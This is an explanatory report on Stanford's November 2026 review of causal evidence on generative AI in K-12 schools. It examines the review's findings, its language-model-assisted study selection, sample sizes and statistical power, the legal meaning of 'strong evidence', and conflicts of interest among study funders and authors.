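# Stanford's November 2026 Review of the Evidence on AI in K-12 Education

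## What is the Stanford review, and what does it conclude?

*The Evidence Base on AI in K-12: A November 2026 Review* is a survey of research on how generative AI affects students and teachers. The AI Hub for Education at Stanford University released it on 10 November 2026. Generative AI is software, such as ChatGPT, that produces new text, images or other content in response to a user's input. K-12 is the American term for schooling from kindergarten to grade 12, roughly ages 5 to 18. Walker, Fesler and colleagues looked for studies that can test whether AI causes an effect, and have now found 52. They conclude that AI looks more promising for learning when students use it to understand and practice than when it does their work for them, though neither use helps consistently. Teachers can save time with AI and give more feedback, but in one trial their students lost motivation.

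### Who published it, and for whom

The AI Hub is a project of Stanford's SCALE Initiative (Systems Change for Advancing Learning and Equity), which is part of the wider Stanford Accelerator for Learning. The Accelerator's overview (Stanford Accelerator for Learning, 2025) lists Susanna Loeb, a professor of education and one of the review's five authors, as SCALE's faculty director. SCALE is concerned that schools rarely manage to spread what research has already shown to work, and the hub applies that concern to AI. The hub began as the Generative AI for Education Hub. *Stanford Research Hub to Focus on AI for K-12 Education*, published by Government Technology, describes the hope that it would give school leaders easier access to evidence about what works. Moon's *Q&A* dates the hub's founding to January 2025. It is an interview for the education policy group FutureEd with Chris Agnew,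 the hub's managing director and another of the review's authors.

The hub's main product is the Research Repository, a searchable collection of academic papers that its staff update every month. Most are preprints, papers made public before peer review. By the end of June 2026 the collection held 1,686 papers. The great majority describe how people use AI or how engineers build it, without measuring its effect on learning. The reviews cover the small share that measure that effect. The hub lists its intended readers as superintendents, state and federal officials, unions, parent groups, technology companies, researchers, and education leaders abroad.

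Two American philanthropies, the Walton Family Foundation and the Overdeck Family Foundation, funded the review with Google.org, Google's charitable arm. Google also co-authored some of the studies under review. The November edition is an interim update, which Walker and colleagues released early because AI is developing so quickly. They plan to publish the next comprehensive edition in spring 2027.

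AI was already common in schools before the review appeared. In April and May 2026, the research organization NORC surveyed 1,017 Americans aged 13 to 17 for Common Sense Media (2026), and 70% said they used AI for schoolwork. Nearly two thirds of those users did so in ways that the resulting report, *Teens in the AI Era*, counts as offloading critical thinking. RAND survey data in eSchool News' *Student use of AI for homework rises* (2026) show that 48% of students from middle school through college had AI help with their homework in May 2025, and 62% did that December. Gallup figures in Brenan's (2026) *Teachers Using AI Say It Frees Up Time for What Matters Most* show that 59% of K-12 educators had used AI tools in the past year. Some districts have since restricted student use. On 2 September 2026, New York City, the country's largest school system, announced a moratorium on student use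 of generative AI in elementary and middle schools. It affects nearly 600,000 students, or two thirds of the city's enrollment, according to Klein's (2026) Education Week article *New York Restricts AI in Elementary and Middle Schools*. Los Angeles, the second largest system, announced a moratorium for all its students. A week after New York's announcement, Klein (2026), in *AI Is Working Its Way Into Everything*, doubted that a district can switch generative AI off at all.

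### How to read the findings

Suppose 200 ninth-graders are learning algebra. In a randomized trial, a computer could pick 100 of them at random to practice with a chatbot while the other 100 practice from a textbook. Because the groups were chosen by chance, they should be alike on average in ability, effort and everything else, so a later difference between them suggests that the chatbot had an effect.

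In a quasi-experiment, researchers might instead compare ninth-graders at a school that bought the chatbot with those at a similar school that did not. They can pick a comparison school with matching earlier scores and adjust for the differences that remain. But they cannot rule out that the school with the chatbot also had more enthusiastic math teachers, which may be why it bought the chatbot.

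In the trial, the chatbot group solves 45 of 50 practice problems and the textbook group solves 35. The chatbot group's score shows performance with AI, which is weak evidence of learning because the chatbot may have done the algebra. A week later, both groups take an unaided test, meaning one without access to AI. The chatbot group averages 72 points and the textbook group 70. Only this second comparison measures what the students can now do by themselves, and a tool can easily raise practice scores while lowering scores on the unaided test.

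Because a two-point gap can be large on one test and small on another, researchers divide the gap by the standard deviation (SD), the usual spread of scores among students. If the SD is 10 points, a two-point gap is an effect of 0.2 SD, enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 58th percentile.

The gap could also be due to chance. Even if the chatbot had no effect, trials of this size would produce a gap of at least two points, in either direction, about 16 times in 100. By convention, researchers call a result statistically significant only when that figure is below 5 in 100, so they would report no significant effect here. With 1,000 students in each group, the same two-point gap would easily be significant. "No significant effect" may therefore mean that a tool does nothing, or that the study was too small to detect its effect. More than half of the 32 studies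 new to the November review had fewer than 200 participants.

### What the March review found

The review's predecessor, *The Evidence Base on AI in K-12* (Fesler, Martinez Claeys and colleagues, 2026), appeared in March 2026 and drew on 20 causal studies. Fourteen were on students and eight on educators, including two on both. None of the student studies took place in American K-12 classrooms. Half were in universities and half in high schools outside the United States. Some experiments lasted only 20 minutes.

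Students usually did better at math practice, programming and writing while they had access to AI. When they no longer had it, the results were mixed, and in some studies students who had practiced with AI did worse than those who had never had it. The review suggests that students might be learning to work with the tool instead of learning the subject, or learning the subject in a form that does not carry over to a test without the tool. It also found that AI made work feel easier and more enjoyable but did not necessarily encourage deeper thought. It connects this to "desirable difficulties", an older idea in learning research that practice that feels harder often leaves a more lasting memory. Chatbots built for tutoring, which give hints or reason step by step, looked more promising than general-purpose chatbots that give students the solution.

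The findings on educators were more positive. Teachers with ChatGPT spent less time preparing lessons, and expert raters saw no drop in quality. Automated feedback on teaching and live suggestions to tutors during sessions improved instruction, with the largest benefits for less experienced and lower-rated tutors. Drawing on these findings, Agnew told Moon that school leaders should "lean into educator use" and go slower with students, especially where nobody supervises them.

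### What the November review kept and what it changed

Walker and colleagues compare each March finding with the new evidence. They treat a finding as supported only if no new study conflicts with it. They count a conflict only when effects go in opposite directions, so a smaller benefit than before is not a conflict. They use "AI for producing work" to mean that students have AI write, solve or code for them, and "AI for learning support" to mean that students use AI to explain material, guide practice or comment on work they did themselves.

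| March 2026 | November 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Students do better with AI at hand; results without it are mixed | AI for learning support appears better for learning than AI for producing work; neither helps consistently | Kept, but qualified by type of use |
| AI makes learning feel better, though perhaps not deeper | Students often report better experiences even where they learn no more | Kept |
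| Tutoring chatbots may beat general-purpose ones, and their teaching design matters | Educational tools do not always beat general-purpose chatbots; design can matter, but which features matter is unclear | First half contradicted, second half qualified |
| Little evidence on student well-being | AI may affect motivation, trust, confidence and well-being | New |
| AI saves teachers time with no evidence of lower quality | AI saves teachers time but can have unintended effects on students | Qualified |
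| Automated feedback and live suggestions improve teaching and student outcomes | AI increases the amount and quality of feedback and the completion of assignments; live suggestions improve teaching | Kept, with a narrower claim about students |
| Less experienced and lower-rated educators gain most | Experience and past performance can shape the effect | Contradicted by one study |

The first row contains the review's main message, which began as an attempt to explain conflicting results. In the March studies, Turkish high school students and American undergraduates who had used general-purpose chatbots did worse afterward without them. In two of the new studies, American college students who had used such chatbots to learn unfamiliar material did better. Walker and colleagues suggest that the students were using the same kind of tool in different ways. This is a sensible guess, but they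 acknowledge that it has little direct evidence behind it. An exploratory analysis within one study is consistent with the idea but does not establish that the manner of use caused the difference. The studies also varied in their tools, tasks and students.

"Neither helps consistently" still allows for gains in some studies. For learning support, the review cites nine new papers that found immediate gains and four that found none. The news site Chalkbeat's article on the review, *AI-generated lesson plans save teachers time. Just don’t let the kids know* (Meltzer, 2026), opens by saying that most AI tools do not help students learn, which is harsher than that tally. The tally is crude, though, because it counts a class of 90 the same as a trial with thousands of students. In its headline for *Is AI Good or Bad for Learning?* (Schwartz, 2026), Education Week said the answer "isn't so simple",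 which is closer to what the review says.

The reversal on design is more surprising. In March, Fesler and colleagues had singled out the difference between tutoring chatbots and general-purpose ones as likely to hold across countries and schools, because they thought it reflected basic facts about how people learn. Eight months later, that result had fared worst of the findings about students. In one new trial, college students learned more from immediate answers with explanations than from a chatbot that began with encouragement and hints. In another, extra prompts about study strategy made no difference to German schoolchildren. The authors now put more weight on the substance of the guidance a tool gives. They see promise in interactive formats, practice that adapts its order to the student, and instructions on how to use the tool, but not enough evidence to rank them.

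Only four of the new studies concern tools for educators, so little new evidence supports the changes to that half of the review. None of the four tested live suggestions to tutors or teachers, so the claim about those suggestions still rests on the March studies. The wording about students is narrower because of two results. AI-assisted feedback led to better revisions but not to significantly better scores on a later test, and AI summaries for teachers led students to complete more assignments but did not raise their scores.

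A single trial in Türkiye accounts for both of the other changes in the educator rows. Teachers there received a general teaching chatbot, and their students' motivation fell even though nobody had told the students about the chatbot. Test scores did not change on average, but they fell among students of the weaker teachers. The March finding that weaker educators gain most came from a different kind of tool, which gave tutors expert-like suggestions during sessions. Both results could be right, but the evidence no longer supports a general rule that weaker educators gain most. This weakens the hope Fesler and colleagues drew from that rule, that AI might narrow the gap between schools because poorer schools employ more novice teachers.

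### What the authors say they do not know

Walker and colleagues do not claim to know whether AI produces lasting learning. Among the American studies newly added to the review, those that found gains on a follow-up test gave that test three days to a week after the lesson. These results don't show whether gains last a school year or whether students can apply what they learned to a new kind of task.

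The update adds little on equity. It remains unclear which students benefit most, which are harmed, and whether better tools reach only some schools. In *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, Diliberti (2026) used RAND surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teenagers and found that higher-income parents use AI more than lower-income parents and encourage their teenagers to use it more. This could contribute to an income gap in AI use for schoolwork.

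The third gap is ordinary use in American schools. Five of the new student studies come from K-12 settings in the United States, up from none in March, but most of the new research still involves college students or other adults. The well-being trials tested apps built for that purpose on college students, so they don't show how daily use of a homework chatbot affects a 12-year-old's confidence or friendships. The review warns against generalizing its findings across American schools and advises leaders to test each tool for a particular purpose in the place where they plan to use it. For example, a school that buys AI to help with feedback could check whether teachers give more useful comments in the time they have, and whether students then do better on work they complete alone.

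## How were 52 studies chosen from 1,686 papers?

The 52 studies come from two rounds of selection. Fesler and colleagues chose 20 from the 818 papers in the Research Repository in October 2025, and Walker and colleagues chose 32 from the 868 added by the end of June 2026. The 52 studies make up 3% of the collection. About 300 of the papers were randomized trials or quasi-experiments, and the two rounds excluded roughly five out of six of those.

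### What is in the Repository

The hub's staff find papers for the Repository by running a keyword search on arXiv, a free archive of preprints. Colleagues at SCALE suggest others, and users of the website can submit their own. In October 2025, 87% of the collection came from arXiv. A language model scores each arXiv paper from 1 to 10 for its relevance to AI in American schools, a researcher confirms or changes the score, and papers with 8 or more enter the Repository. Studies of college students can qualify if they seem useful to schools, and in October 2025 almost two thirds of the papers dealt with higher education. Nobody checks the quality of a paper's methods at this stage.

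A language model then tags each paper by the use of AI, the user, the age group, the goal and the study design. In the October 2025 collection, 46% of papers were descriptive and another 46% were technical, which means that they built or benchmarked a system. Only 8% carried the tag for randomized trials and 5% the tag for quasi-experiments. (A paper can have several tags.)

The collection has grown too fast for a small team to read. It had 28 papers from before 2023. The AI Hub for Education's *Research Study Repository* page showed 1,278 in April 2026, and about 400 more had been added by the end of June. The tags are also only a rough guide. The hub's *Impact* page, which lists randomized trials, had 143 entries in May 2026, ranging from a chatbot program in Nigerian schools to a paper on giving a humanoid robot more empathetic gestures.

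### From 868 papers to 32

| Step | March 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers considered | 818 | 868 |
| Randomized trials and quasi-experiments | 103 | 201 |
| Screened by a language model | 103 | 185 |
| Passed the screen for methods | 61 | 81 |
| Added by hand, unscreened | Not reported | 16 |
| Sent to researchers | Not reported | 97 |
| Accepted | 20 | 32 |

In the November round, Walker and colleagues gave 185 papers to Gemini 3.0 Flash, a Google language model, and asked it to score each one from 1 to 3 on eight dimensions. They excluded the 104 papers that scored 1 on at least one dimension. The team found another 16 papers while preparing the review and sent these straight to human readers.

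The dimensions come from a handbook, now in version 5.0, that the What Works Clearinghouse (2022) uses to judge education research for the US Department of Education. In the handbook's terms, they cover the following questions.

| Dimension | Question | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Construct validity | Does the test measure what it claims to? | A test of reading comprehension covers only reading fluency |
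| Outcome reliability | Would the test give similar scores if repeated? | Two markers often disagree about the same essay |
| Outcome alignment | Is the test fair to both groups? | It uses words that only the AI group practiced |
| Consistent data collection | Did both groups' results come from the same procedure? | One group's dropout figures come from the program, the other's from school records |
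| Confounding factors | Does anything besides the tool separate the groups completely? | One teacher takes all the AI classes and no others |
| Assignment to conditions | How did people end up in each group? | Researchers move students to the other group after a random draw |
| Compositional change | Who left or joined after assignment? | Struggling students quit one group before the test |
| Baseline equivalence | Were the groups similar at the start? | The AI group began well ahead |

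One of the 32 is a trial by Chung and colleagues (2026), in which 770 Taiwanese high school students learned Python programming with the same AI tutor for five months. Some got practice problems in an order that adapted to their behavior, and the rest got them in a fixed order from easy to hard. Walker and colleagues do not publish scores for individual papers, but this one might have scored well for several reasons. The outcome was a certification exam taken without AI, which is a plausible measure of programming skill and fair to both groups, since they took the same course. Both groups used the same tutor, so the tutor can't explain a difference between them, and students were assigned to the groups at random. Compositional change is harder to rule out without knowing how many students in each group took the exam. If more of the weaker students dropped out of one group during the five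 months, its average would rise without anyone having learned more.

A paper that gets through the screen goes to a Stanford researcher, who fills in a questionnaire based on the same handbook and marks the paper Include, Exclude or Needs Additional Review. Two more researchers read any paper marked Needs Additional Review. Of the 97 papers, 32 were ultimately marked Include. Walker and colleagues do not break down the other 65 by reason, so it is unclear how many had weak designs and how many were off topic.

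The November team accepted only studies of generative AI, while the March team had also accepted some studies of older kinds of AI. The 20 March studies include a 2021 trial of automated essay feedback in Brazil and a 2018 trial of smart glasses that showed teachers which students were struggling. The number of studies on generative AI is therefore somewhat smaller than 52.

### How the federal handbook judges a study

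The US Department of Education founded the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to help schools see which programs are backed by good research. Its reviewers must pass an exam on the standards, and several of them usually work on each study. They give every finding one of three ratings. Randomized trials that lose few participants can receive "Meets WWC Standards Without Reservations". Quasi-experiments can receive at most "Meets WWC Standards With Reservations", because their groups may differ in ways that nobody measured. All other findings are rated as not meeting the standards.

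Some of the tests behind these ratings are numerical. A quasi-experiment passes on baseline equivalence if its groups differ by no more than 0.05 SD at the start. If they differ by between 0.05 and 0.25 SD, the analysis must include a statistical adjustment for the difference. Above 0.25 SD the finding fails, because adjustment can't be trusted to correct so large a difference. When participants drop out, the Clearinghouse estimates how much their loss could have biased the result and treats a possible bias of 0.05 SD or more as high.

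Walker and colleagues used these criteria but did not conduct Clearinghouse reviews, and their ratings are not interchangeable with the Clearinghouse's. They rate each paper as a whole, whereas the Clearinghouse rates each finding separately and can accept a paper's exam result while rejecting its survey result. They also use the same label, "strong causal evidence", for randomized trials and quasi-experiments, although their tables distinguish the two.

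The Clearinghouse also considers who wrote the test, which none of the eight dimensions covers. It is concerned that tests made by a study's researchers or a product's developer can give different results from independent ones, and for some subjects it won't base its judgment of a program on them. This matters for AI tools because companies evaluate their own products and researchers often write a short test for a single experiment.

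The Clearinghouse is also stricter about location, requiring most of a study's participants to be in the United States or one of five other English-speaking countries (Australia, Britain, Canada, Ireland and New Zealand). At least ten of the 32 new studies took place elsewhere, including the Taiwanese trial. The Stanford team had good reason to drop this rule, since it would have excluded some of the review's largest school trials. But readers then have to judge how well a result from Sierra Leone or Germany applies to Ohio.

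### "Strong" evidence in the review and in the law

American school officials already use "strong evidence" as a legal term. The Every Student Succeeds Act of 2015, the main federal law on schools, ties some funding to "evidence-based" activities. The U.S. Code's *Definitions* section requires a statistically significant effect on student or other relevant outcomes, and grades the evidence by type of study. At least one well-designed and well-implemented experiment counts as strong evidence, a quasi-experiment as moderate, and a correlational study that controls for selection bias as promising.

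The statute does not mention sample size or the number of schools. Those conditions come from federal regulations, which the U.S. Department of Education's *Definitions and Selection Criteria That Apply to Direct Grant Programs* (2017) revised to match the statute more closely. As the What Works Clearinghouse applies them, strong evidence requires at least 350 people, more than one site, and no negative effects that override the positive one. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *Evidence based improvement strategies* (2023) gives schools the same thresholds, as does Evidence for ESSA's *Standards and Procedures* (2026), the rulebook of a non-governmental service that rates school programs.

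The review uses "strong causal evidence" for any study that can credibly measure an effect, whatever that effect turns out to be, but the law uses "strong evidence" only for a program that has been shown to work. The largest new trial in American schools meets the review's standard but not the law's. It randomized 6,997 students in 20 schools, easily clearing the thresholds for size and sites, but the AI tutor produced no significant overall gain on the delayed test.

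None of the five new studies of American schoolchildren has a main result that would qualify an AI tool for the top legal grade. One is the 6,997-student trial, one is a randomized trial with only 58 students, and three are quasi-experiments. A company could truthfully advertise that its product appears in Stanford's "strong causal evidence" even if the study found no benefit, and a superintendent applying for a federal grant could easily misread that claim.

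Official labels have caused similar confusion before. The Kentucky Department of Education warns its schools that some recommendations the Clearinghouse rated "strong" reach only the third level under the federal law. Version 5.0 of the handbook aligned the Clearinghouse's ratings with the federal definitions. The Stanford review uses "strong" in yet another sense in its phrase "strong causal evidence."

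### How the studies became findings

After choosing the studies, Walker and colleagues compared them with the March findings and labeled the evidence as supporting, conflicting or new. "New" meant that the March review had not covered the topic, such as how a teacher's use of AI affects students' motivation. One researcher drafted each finding, a second checked it against the studies, and at least two others reviewed it. The team used language models to edit the text.

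Only opposite effects count as a conflict, because the tools, settings, durations and tests vary too much between studies for differences in size to mean much. That is reasonable, but the rule treats studies that find no effect oddly. If one trial found that an AI tutor helps and five later trials found no difference, none of the five would count as conflicting with the first, even though together they should lower a reader's confidence in it. One small trial that found harm would be enough to change the label. The review partly makes up for this in its wording, for instance by saying that neither type of use "consistently improves learning".

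The reviewers did not compute a pooled estimate, which is a single average effect across studies. When the What Works Clearinghouse combines studies of one program, it weights each effect by one divided by the square of its standard error, so large studies count for more. If a trial with 90 students found a gain of 0.40 SD and one with 1,400 students found 0.05 SD, counting positive results would give two successes, but the weighted average would be only about 0.07 SD.

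Still, an average is only useful if the studies measure roughly the same thing. The 52 include studies of a well-being app, a math tutor and a tool that drafts comments for teaching assistants, so their combined average wouldn't describe any product a school could buy. Pooling might make sense for a narrower group, such as studies that compare AI tutors with ordinary practice on later exams. Without pooling, a school leader can learn from the review whether results were generally positive or negative, but not how large a gain to expect.

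### What the selection could have missed

The heavy use of arXiv is the most obvious weakness. Computer scientists routinely post there, while economists and education researchers often publish elsewhere. Fesler and colleagues also noted that their search required the words "education" and either "AI" or "artificial intelligence", which favors recent papers because the term has become more common. Walker and colleagues acknowledge that they may have missed papers, but argue that journals are slow and that leaving out preprints would exclude important recent work. The Clearinghouse also accepts complete working papers. The Stanford team widened the search by asking several language models to find more causal studies.

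The reference list suggests that the wider search was worthwhile. Of the 32 accepted studies, 14 are cited to arXiv and 18 to journals, conference proceedings, company reports and other paper archives, though some of those 18 may have been on arXiv first. If most papers in the Repository still come from arXiv, papers from elsewhere have been much more likely to be accepted. Any good studies still missing are therefore probably in the places the team searches least systematically. A poor search cannot explain every absence, however, because a few well-known trials are in the Repository but not in the review.

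Walker and colleagues acknowledge that the language model may also have thrown out good studies. Their main safeguard, having at least two people read every study discussed in the findings, only protects against including bad ones. In the March round, the model graded papers too harshly on compositional change and outcome reliability, so the team dropped both dimensions from the screen. The November appendix lists all eight dimensions again and doesn't mention dropping any or testing the model's accuracy. The share of papers that passed fell from 59% to 44%, which could be because the papers were weaker or because the screen was harsher.

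Walker and colleagues present the rule about scores of 1 as a way to avoid excluding relevant papers, and it is lenient because a paper can pass with a 2 on every dimension. But small errors add up over eight dimensions. If the model wrongly gave sound studies a 1 on each dimension 5% of the time, and the errors were independent, about a third of sound studies would fail. The true error rate is unknown. Researchers could estimate it by reading a random sample of the 104 excluded papers. If they read 30 and found none worth including, they could be fairly confident that the model had wrongly excluded fewer than one in ten of the 104.

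A smaller problem is that one paper in the reference list may fall outside the review's dates. The November round covers papers published from 1 October 2025 to 30 June 2026, but an experiment by Contractor and Reyes on American undergraduates has an arXiv number from July 2026. ArXiv assigns the number when a paper first appears there and keeps it through every revision, so any earlier version must have been public somewhere else. Most likely, a draft was in circulation before July and the Stanford team cited the latest version, as researchers normally do. But the paper could also be among the 16 that the team found while preparing the review. In that case the cut-off was looser than stated, and other papers from the same summer did not get an equal chance of being included.

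Not all the studies new to the November review are recent. The review counts a German study of a chatbot for physics data, by Henze and colleagues, as a 2026 journal article. The Repository's list of trials includes a preprint with the same title from December 2024, well before the March review's cut-off, but the study is not among the 20 that Fesler and colleagues accepted. The preprint may have been added to the Repository late, the journal version may be better, or the same study may have been judged differently in the two rounds.

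## How much weight can the 52 studies bear?

The designs appear strong. The review's tables list 48 of the 52 studies as randomized trials and only four as quasi-experiments. The bigger problems are the participants, most of whom were not schoolchildren, and the sample sizes, which in many studies were too small to detect the gains a school could realistically expect.

### Who took part

Forty-two of the studies test tools for students and 12 test tools for educators. Two trials count in both groups. In a British trial, human tutors checked an AI tutor's messages before students saw them. A Brazilian trial compared essay feedback from AI alone with feedback from AI and human graders together.

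Only ten of the 28 new student studies involved schoolchildren, five in the United States and five in Taiwan, Germany or Sierra Leone. The other 18 involved adults, nearly all in higher education. None of the 28 included children below grade 5, so they provide no evidence on most of the elementary years that New York's moratorium covers.

Only three of the five American school studies measured what children learned in ordinary schools. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used records from ALEKS, an online math platform, to track how long schoolchildren spent on problems, but its measure of retained knowledge comes from a placement test for people entering college. *An experimental evaluation of an AI-powered interactive learning platform* (Heldreth, Akrong and colleagues, 2026) tested Learn Your Way, a Google research tool that isn't meant for classrooms,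 with 60 Chicago-area high school students in a lab.

The number of studies with science and technology outcomes also rose, from 3 to 16, and the number with social-emotional outcomes rose from 3 to 11. Math and reading gained fewer studies. Walker and colleagues suggest that the increase in science and technology reflects the number of college studies, which more often deal with science and computing.

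The studies also differ enormously in length and size, as this selection from both rounds shows.

| What the researchers tested | Participants | Duration | Sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| A way of checking coding plans made with AI | College students | A set of coding tasks | 20 |
| Learn Your Way against a digital textbook | US high school students | One 90-minute session, with a follow-up test | 60 |
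| A Socratic chatbot against an ordinary one | German trainee teachers | 5 minutes | 65 |
| AI companions for social dilemmas | University students | 14 days | 134 |
| A well-being app | US undergraduates | 6 weeks | 486 |
| Adaptive order of programming practice | Taiwanese high school students | 5 months | 770 |
| Google's Guided Learning in math lessons | Grades 7–8 in Sierra Leone | 8 weeks | 1,423 |
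| A chatbot for teachers | Grades 5–12 in Türkiye | One semester | 193 teachers, 2,816 students |
| AI study messages in an online economics course | Undergraduates in Türkiye | One semester | 28,833 |

### What a small study can miss

Statistical power is the chance that a study will find a significant effect when the effect is real. In the earlier example, half of 200 ninth-graders practice algebra with a chatbot. Suppose the chatbot truly raises their scores by 0.20 SD. If researchers ran the trial many times, the gap between the groups would average 0.20 SD but vary from trial to trial, because chance would put different students in each group. The standard error is the typical size of that variation. For two equal groups, it is 2 divided by the square root of the total number of students, or 0.14 SD here.

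A gap must be at least 1.96 standard errors, or 0.28 SD, to count as significant. If a chatbot's true effect were 0.20 SD, only about 29% of trials would find a gap that large, and the rest would find no significant effect even though the chatbot works.

Researchers usually aim for 80% power. To reach it, the true effect must be 0.84 standard errors above the threshold for significance, or 2.8 standard errors in all. This gives a simple formula for the minimum detectable effect, the smallest true effect that a study would probably find:

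minimum detectable effect ≈ 2.8 × 2/√N = 5.6/√N

N is the total number of students, and the formula assumes that researchers assign them individually to two equal groups.

| Total students | Minimum detectable effect | Chance of detecting a true effect of 0.20 SD |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.25 SD | 7% |
| 50 | 0.79 SD | 11% |
| 100 | 0.56 SD | 17% |
| 200 | 0.40 SD | 29% |
| 1,000 | 0.18 SD | 89% |
| 7,000 | 0.07 SD | Over 99% |

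Half of the 28 new student studies had 148 participants or fewer. For 148 participants, the formula gives 0.46 SD. For comparison, the five-month Taiwanese trial found a gain of 0.15 SD, and the eight-week trial in Sierra Leone found 0.26 SD.

A finding of no significant difference therefore doesn't rule out a meaningful benefit or harm. Even if the trial with 200 students found no gap at all, the 95% confidence interval for the chatbot's effect, the range of true effects that fit the data reasonably well, would run from a loss of 0.28 SD to a gain of 0.28 SD.

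The four new papers that found no immediate gain from learning support had between 50 and 124 participants, and three of them compared three conditions. If those three split students equally and put each student in only one condition, a comparison of any two conditions could reliably detect only effects of 0.6 to 0.8 SD or more. Pretests might have let the studies detect smaller effects, but the four papers are still weak evidence that the tools do nothing. The trial with 6,997 American students found no significant overall gain, and that result is much harder to dismiss.

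Small studies can also overstate benefits. With 60 students, a gap must be about 0.5 SD to be statistically significant by the usual test. If the true benefit is 0.2 SD, every significant positive result from a study that size will overstate it at least twofold. The Learn Your Way result was barely significant. Heldreth and colleagues used one-sided tests, which check for a difference in only one direction, and got p-values of 0.029 and 0.03 on their two assessments. The more common two-sided test would roughly double both, to about 0.06, so neither would be significant. One-sided tests are defensible when researchers have predicted the direction, as these did, but a result that depends on that choice needs repeating with more students.

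### Classes, schools and pretests

In schools, researchers often have to assign whole classes, because a teacher can't easily teach half the room with AI and the other half without it. Classmates share a teacher and much else, so their scores tend to be similar, and each extra classmate adds less information than a student from elsewhere would. If a class has m students and a share ρ of the variation in scores lies between classes, the study needs 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many students to have the same power as one that assigns students individually. With eight classes of 25 students and a ρ of 0.15, that factor is 4.6. The 200 students then provide about as much information as 43 students assigned individually, and the minimum detectable effect rises from 0.40 to about 0.85 SD.

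A good pretest lets a study detect smaller effects. Much of the variation in students' scores comes from differences that existed before the study, and researchers can subtract the part that earlier scores predict. If a pretest explains half the variation, the minimum detectable effect for 200 individually assigned students falls from 0.40 to 0.28 SD.

When a whole school adopts a tool, the number of schools matters more than the number of students. *Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) compared six Tennessee schools that used Coursemojo, an AI assistant for reading and writing lessons, with six that did not. A second *Coursemojo Efficacy Study* (Schechter, Gulemetova and colleagues, 2025) compared two Texas schools that used it with 11 that did not. The Texas study is weaker, even though it had more students (3,327 against 2,203), because anything else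 unusual about those two schools, such as an excellent new reading coach, would look like an effect of the software. Adding more students from the same schools would not solve this problem.

A study's largest number may overstate the evidence for its findings. The ALEKS paper uses 3.2 million interactions to measure study time, but its main result on retained knowledge rests on 6,698 answers to 66 test questions. The confidence interval for that result runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds of a correct answer. Two of the four new educator studies had hundreds of undergraduates between them but only 11 teaching assistants each, which is very few for judging how educators in general would use a tool.

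### What could a school with 200 students learn?

The review's advice to test tools locally is sound, but few schools have enough students to measure a modest effect on test scores. A school that randomly assigns 200 individual students and has a good pretest will probably detect an effect of 0.28 SD, but could easily miss gains like those in Taiwan and Sierra Leone.

The school could still rule out a large loss. If the two groups had the same average score after adjustment for the pretest, the confidence interval would exclude losses of more than about 0.2 SD. That would be useful to know about a tool that mainly saves teachers time.

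A school could detect smaller effects with the same students by having everyone take a turn with the tool. Half the students, chosen at random, would use it for one unit and work without it for the next, while the other half did the reverse. Each student then serves as their own comparison. If scores on the two unaided unit tests correlate at 0.7, the minimum detectable effect falls to about 0.15 SD. But habits or knowledge from the first unit can carry over into the second, and the design can't measure the effect of a full year of use. Alternatively, four similar schools could run the same trial and combine their results. With 800 students assigned individually, they could detect an effect of 0.20 SD even without a pretest.

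Some of the most useful local measures track what teachers and students do, rather than test scores. In one of the new American studies, teaching assistants with AI suggestions gave nearly twice as much feedback, a change that a school could spot within weeks. Usage records are also easy to check. Students in the two Texas schools were supposed to use Coursemojo daily, but Schechter and colleagues found that they used it on an average of 22 days in a 180-day school year. A principal who saw such low use in November would know to ask teachers why before comparing exam results.

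### Who ran and paid for the studies

Google or its employees wrote or co-wrote three of the 52 studies, and all three test Google's own AI. Heldreth and colleagues disclose in the preprint of the Learn Your Way study that Google paid for the research and employs six of the ten authors. The other four work for Bold Insight, the research firm that recruited the students. Google also helped design the study, analyze the results and decide to submit the paper for publication. The other two studies are the trial in Sierra Leone, which Google published as a technical report with Fab AI, and the British tutoring trial, which Google ran with the education company Eedi.

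The results may still be right. Heldreth and colleagues assigned students at random, the people who scored the written answers did not know which tool each student had used, and the data are in public repositories. But all three studies reported results favorable to Google's tools. This could be because the tools work, or because a company is less likely to publish a trial that fails. The published papers can't settle the question, because any unpublished trials would be missing from them. A public register that listed company trials before their results were known would help.

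The Coursemojo studies come from LXD Research, which describes itself as an independent firm. Its founder, Rachel Schechter, is the lead author of both. The Michael & Susan Dell Foundation writes that Coursemojo "ran independent studies on two district partners", which suggests that Coursemojo at least initiated them. Coursemojo hosts both reports on its website. The acknowledgments in the Tennessee report list the district and the participants but no funder. LXD also awarded Coursemojo a certificate for "moderate" evidence under federal law. It based the certificate on its own research, so even if the firm is independent of Coursemojo, the certificate is not an independent check on the firm.

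Both studies measured outcomes with state tests that neither company wrote, which is reassuring. Evidence for ESSA also describes both studies in its register. Still, the summaries deserve some caution. In the Tennessee summary, 53% of students gave Coursemojo high ratings for helping them learn, but the figure in the full report by Schechter and colleagues is 39.7%. The figures may come from different rounds of the survey, but a busy superintendent is more likely to see the higher one.

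It is harder to say which result the company behind ALEKS would prefer. Four of the study's five authors work for McGraw Hill, which owns the platform, and the fifth had been an intern there. A publisher of paid software might welcome evidence that free chatbots harm learning. But Rismanchian and colleagues also argue that students who copy answers from a chatbot can cause ALEKS to credit them with knowledge they lack, which does not help sell the product. The employees had access to records that outsiders rarely see. Other researchers can request anonymized data, and the result would be more convincing if a team with no connection to McGraw Hill reanalyzed the data and confirmed it.

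Susanna Loeb, one of the review's authors, also co-authored *Tutor CoPilot* (Wang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024), a trial of live AI suggestions for human tutors. So did Carly Robinson, whom the review credits as its reviewer. The trial's lead author worked part-time for the company that provided the tutoring. Loeb's involvement creates no obvious financial interest, and Wang and colleagues published their hypotheses and analysis plan before they had access to the data. Researchers who know a field well enough to review it have often done some of the work in it. But this trial is the main support for the review's claim about live suggestions, and the review's table says that students mastered individual lessons better but omits that their end-of-year math scores did not significantly improve. Someone who hadn't worked on the trial should have had the final say on how to summarize it.

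Authorship also overlaps among four of the larger trials. Alp Sungu worked on the Turkish trial of chatbots in math practice, the Turkish trial of a chatbot for teachers and the American trial with 6,997 students. Hamsa and Osbert Bastani worked on the math practice trial and the Taiwanese trial. The overlap is not a conflict of interest, and these are some of the strongest studies in the collection, but they provide less independent confirmation than trials by four unconnected teams would.

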